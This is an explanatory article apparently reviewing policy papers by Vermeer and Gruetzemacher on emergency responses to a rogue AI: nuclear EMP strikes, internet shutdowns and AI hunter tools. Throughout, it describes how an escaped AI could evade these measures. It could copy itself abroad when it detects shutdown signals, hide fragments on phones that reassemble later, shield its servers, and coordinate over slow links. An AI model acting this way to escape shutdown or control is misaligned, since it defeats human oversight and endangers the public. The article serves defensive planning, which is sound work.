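Vermeer therefore considered only options that could reach the whole world and that one country could start alone. Vermeer ruled out missile strikes on power plants and computing sites, as well as high-powered microwave weapons, because a first look suggested that they couldn't be scaled up enough. Iran's drones disabled two Amazon zones in March 2026, but the United States alone has about 4,000 data centers. Vermeer also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data center or splitting up a network,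 but noted that they probably belong in any overall strategy. A government would presumably try those first, so the paper is mostly about last resorts.

### A nuclear explosion at the edge of space

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse starts with the gamma rays from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. The rays travel down into the air and knock electrons out of its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and as they turn they give off a burst of radio energy. This burst reaches the ground over a huge area, while the blast and heat stay far above.

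The pulse has three parts. The first is the fastest and strongest. According to *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), it often peaks within a few nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond. The second resembles the effect of lightning. The third is much slower and drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on the first part because it can destroy electronics directly.

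At its strongest, the fast pulse produces about 50,000 volts per meter. A wire one centimeter long could pick up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. Savage and colleagues find that a bigger explosion does little to increase the strongest field on the ground.

The height of the explosion makes more difference. To get the strongest fields on the ground, it generally has to take place less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, a circle with a radius of 180 kilometers, gets more than three-quarters of it. To cover an area A with fields that strong, a country needs roughly N = A / 100,000 explosions:

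| Area to cover | Square kilometers | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | 80 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100 for the first row because the areas are estimates read off a chart. If each missile produced one explosion, covering a tenth of the world's land would use more than a third of the 400 American silo missiles. Some of the explosions would have to be above the United States, since a worldwide AI would be running there too.

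Popular warnings that a single bomb could black out the whole country usually refer to an explosion several hundred kilometers up, which produces a weaker field over a much larger area. That field might damage a power grid because of its long lines, but it would be a poor way to destroy servers inside buildings.

### Why the servers might survive

Walls weaken the pulse. Engineers measure the protection in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB cuts the field to a tenth. A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 dB. Brick and concrete provide less, though still a significant amount. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), published by the US cybersecurity agency, recommends at least 30 dB for sites that can tolerate only minutes of interruption and 80 dB for those that can tolerate only seconds.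 With a field of E₀ outside, the field inside is E₀ × 10^(−dB/20):

| Protection | Field inside, volts per meter | Voltage in a 1 cm wire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 |
| 20 dB | 5,000 | 50 |
| 30 dB | About 1,600 | 16 |
| 80 dB | 5 | 0.05 |

CISA estimates that the 30 dB level of protection costs far less than 1 percent of the system's price at many sites. An owner who followed the government's advice would also be protecting any rogue AI that later took over the building. An AI with money could pay for the protection without the owner.

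The power grid is more exposed because its lines are so long. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, found that the slow part of the pulse alone could collapse the grid across several states or more, though none of its scenarios produced a nationwide collapse. A blackout would eventually cut off an AI's power too. But a data center whose generators survived could run for another day or more, while homes and water plants without backup would lose power at once.

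Specialists disagree about how bad the damage would be. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group backed by the US Air Force, argues that EPRI's tests understated the failure rates of the grid's protective relays, and that EPRI chose explosion sites that would not produce the strongest fields (EDTF 2019). The only real evidence comes from tests in the early 1960s. An American explosion over the Pacific in July 1962 knocked out about 300 streetlights in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometers away, but most of the city's lights stayed on. Electronics have changed a lot since then, and Vermeer sees no practical way to settle the question without setting off another explosion.

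*voyantvoid's shortform*, an online post by a reader of the paper, suggests making AI chips more vulnerable in advance by attaching long cables that would pick up more of the pulse. This would be cheap, but an AI with a helper on site could have the cables removed, and every data center that kept them would be easier for a hostile country to destroy.

### Spacing the explosions, and the risk of retaliation

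The explosions could not all happen at once. Each one fills the air below it with free electrons that would interfere with the next pulse, so the attacker has to wait for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody has published how long this takes. Assuming ten minutes for illustration, 150 explosions in sequence would take 149 × 10 minutes, or about 25 hours. If the attacker could work on ten distant regions at the same time, with 15 explosions in each, it would take 140 minutes. Either way, an AI outside the first areas would have time to notice and prepare.

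Other nuclear powers' satellites would also detect the American missiles, and officers in Moscow or Beijing could not tell from the launch that the target was software. They would have at most about half an hour to judge the warning, as American officers would if the roles were reversed. The first explosions would probably make matters worse. During the Cold War, American planners feared that the Soviet Union would open a nuclear war with this kind of pulse, to cut the president off from the forces that would retaliate. Vermeer warns that without agreement or credible signals beforehand, a pulse attack would look the same as a first strike and invite a response in kind.

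A hotline message might help, but the recipients would have to believe it and then accept the destruction of their own electronics. If they believed it, they could probably take less drastic action against the machines on their territory. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion. If governments can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region is likely to be better than an electromagnetic pulse. If they can't, a pulse may leave the AI with shielded machines and stored copies while people lose the power and communications they need to fight it.

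### Three ways to disrupt the internet

An internet shutdown has the more modest aim of keeping the AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies. People would still have to remove those copies and organize that work without the internet.

The internet has no main switch. It consists of many thousands of separate networks that pass traffic to one another, and Vermeer considers three parts of this arrangement:

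- Routing. Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest international carriers all withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these carriers, many are outside the United States, and automatic safeguards at other networks might undo the change. An AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
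- Names. The domain name system translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of this system, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve stopped, other servers would go on using saved copies of the information, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses and hardly notice.
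- Physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks to one another, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would remain. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

A partial shutdown would slow copying much more than coordination. If congestion left the AI with a thousandth of its normal connection speed, the 500-gigabyte copy that took under seven minutes in the earlier example would take about four and a half days. A short text command would still take less than a millisecond to transmit, so copies already in place could keep working together.

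A shutdown would cause economic harm at once, because payments, deliveries, industrial controls and emergency services depend on the same connections. Vermeer expects massive economic damage and significant harm to people if it came without preparation.

### How fast Iran went offline

Governments have shut down the internet in a single country many times. Iran did so on 8 January 2026, during anti-government protests. Belson (2026) timed the shutdown in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, using data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Total traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC and fell by nearly 90 percent within half an hour. It was effectively zero by about 18:45, two hours and 15 minutes after the collapse began.

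Much earlier, at 11:50, Iranian networks had stopped announcing 98.5 percent of their addresses in the newer of the internet's two numbering systems. An AI that recognized this as a warning would have had hours to send copies abroad.

Traffic did not recover properly until 27 January, 19 days after the shutdown began. A second shutdown started on 28 February, the day the American and Israeli bombing began, and lasted 87 days. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic during this second shutdown at well under 1 percent of its earlier level. On the first day of the recovery, traffic reached only 40 percent of the year's peak. IT Brief New Zealand reported that it later climbed to as much as 90 percent of its earlier level before settling at about 59 percent.

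Iran had practice at shutting down its internet before January 2026. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), which uses outage records kept by researchers at Georgia Tech, found that Iranian providers disconnected at very different times in November 2019. By 2025 the government could block most foreign traffic while leaving approved users connected. The January 2026 shutdown was broader and apparently rushed. Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) reports that it also took down domestic networks and phone services.

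Even so, some connections survived. About 3 percent of the networks that IODA tests still seemed to respond in January, though this could be a measurement error. During the second shutdown, Bitcoin activity in Iran rose from roughly 20 percent of its normal level to more than 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The transaction data do not show how people connected. But Bitcoin payments are only a few hundred bytes each, so a network too slow for ordinary use can carry many of them and could carry an AI's commands just as well.

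The Iranian government was trying to control people, and it largely succeeded by cutting them off from the outside world. To stop an AI, it would also have had to cut off machines inside the country from each other. A worldwide shutdown would require nearly 200 countries to do this at about the same time, and most have never tried.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

Vermeer describes two AI tools that a government might release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative. A hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but removing its restrictions could turn it into a second rogue AI. The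 hunter's main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI has to steal its computing power.

### Time to act and time to agree

Most of these options would take longer to agree on than to carry out. In the table, the one-day figure for names comes from Vermeer, and the flight time comes from the nuclear launch chain. The other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Electromagnetic pulse | Internet shutdown | AI tools |
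|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and identification | Assumed complete, except for exact locations | Assumed complete, except for exact locations | Assumed complete, except for exact locations |
| Decision and coordination | Minutes if the president acts alone, days or more to persuade other nuclear powers | Hours or days with American companies, unknown with foreign ones | Unknown, as no rules exist for releasing them |
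| Preparation | Unknown, as there is no public plan | Hours with a rehearsed plan, days or weeks without one | Months or years to build and test them |
| Travel | About 30 minutes per missile | Seconds for commands, hours for crews | Seconds to reach the first machines |
| Effect | A microsecond per explosion, hours for a series | Minutes to hours for routing, about a day for names, days or more for cables and exchanges | Unknown |

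The president could order an electromagnetic pulse through the same short authorization chain as any other nuclear strike, but this would mean skipping the consultations that might prevent a war. Shutting down the internet would require help from private companies. The Communications Act of 1934 allows a president to close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and the act would give no authority over carriers in other countries.

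### A reviewer's answer

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University who had reviewed the paper for RAND, took a partly different view in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026. Gruetzemacher (2026) agrees that a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult, but points out that a government can disrupt an AI without one. The copying times above support this, at least for an AI that is still spreading. Gruetzemacher concedes that some spread would probably continue.

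Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also disagree about when to use AI tools. Vermeer suggests using them to stop the AI. Gruetzemacher would first cut off the AI's power, computers and networks, because the tools cannot stop it quickly, and then use them to clean up.

The cleanup could take longer than the shutdown itself. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on phones and home computers, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are lifting the restrictions, it puts the AI back together. The rebuilt AI would run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first defeat. A government would therefore have to keep the networks down until it had searched them, or replace much of the equipment. A determined government can keep a shutdown going for months, as Iran did for 87 days, but this does great harm to its people.

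Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how severe the incident is, and the more drastic ones need approval from higher up. The staff of a single data center could use automatic switches that trip when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Shutting down cloud regions or networks to fight a hostile AI requires national security authority. Cutting off power across whole countries, which could endanger billions of people, needs the highest political approval and very strong evidence. As a rule of thumb, a government should take a measure only when the damage from the AI is about to exceed the damage from the measure.

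Officials would struggle to apply this rule during a crisis because they would have to estimate both quantities within hours. Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection, verification and most aspects of international coordination, although noticing and tracing the agents took days in July 2026.

### Whether to prepare such options anyway

Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. The paper also makes a case for planning. Its options look poor partly because one country has to carry them out alone at the last minute. If governments and companies had agreed beforehand on who disconnects what, they could use many local shutdowns instead of one worldwide measure. The players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a detailed response plan for the same reason.

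Preparation can also reduce the harm from a shutdown. A country with stored food, spare medicines and power plants that staff can run by hand would suffer less from a week without networks, so its leaders could order a shutdown on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher hopes that such preparation would also deter a hostile AI, but this is doubtful because an AI that knew about the plans might equally hide for longer and copy itself more widely before doing anything noticeable.

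Some safeguards would have to be in place before an AI escaped. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence remains bound by the limits of computation and physics, so engineers can build defenses on those limits. One proposal is an AI chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a valid license. The Center for a New American Security suggested such chips in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to protect it against tampering, every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part, and chips already in use would be unaffected.

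The strongest argument against preparing a shutdown is that somebody could misuse it. Iran used its switch to silence protesters. Hackers or the AI itself might trigger one to cause chaos, which would be easier if a damaged switch disconnected by default, as Gruetzemacher advises. A system that needs several people at different organizations to act together is harder to abuse, but also slower.

This objection applies much less to modest preparations. The operators of the 20 largest exchanges could agree on which links to cut first, keep a list of the engineers who can do it, and test a way of reaching them when phones and email are down.
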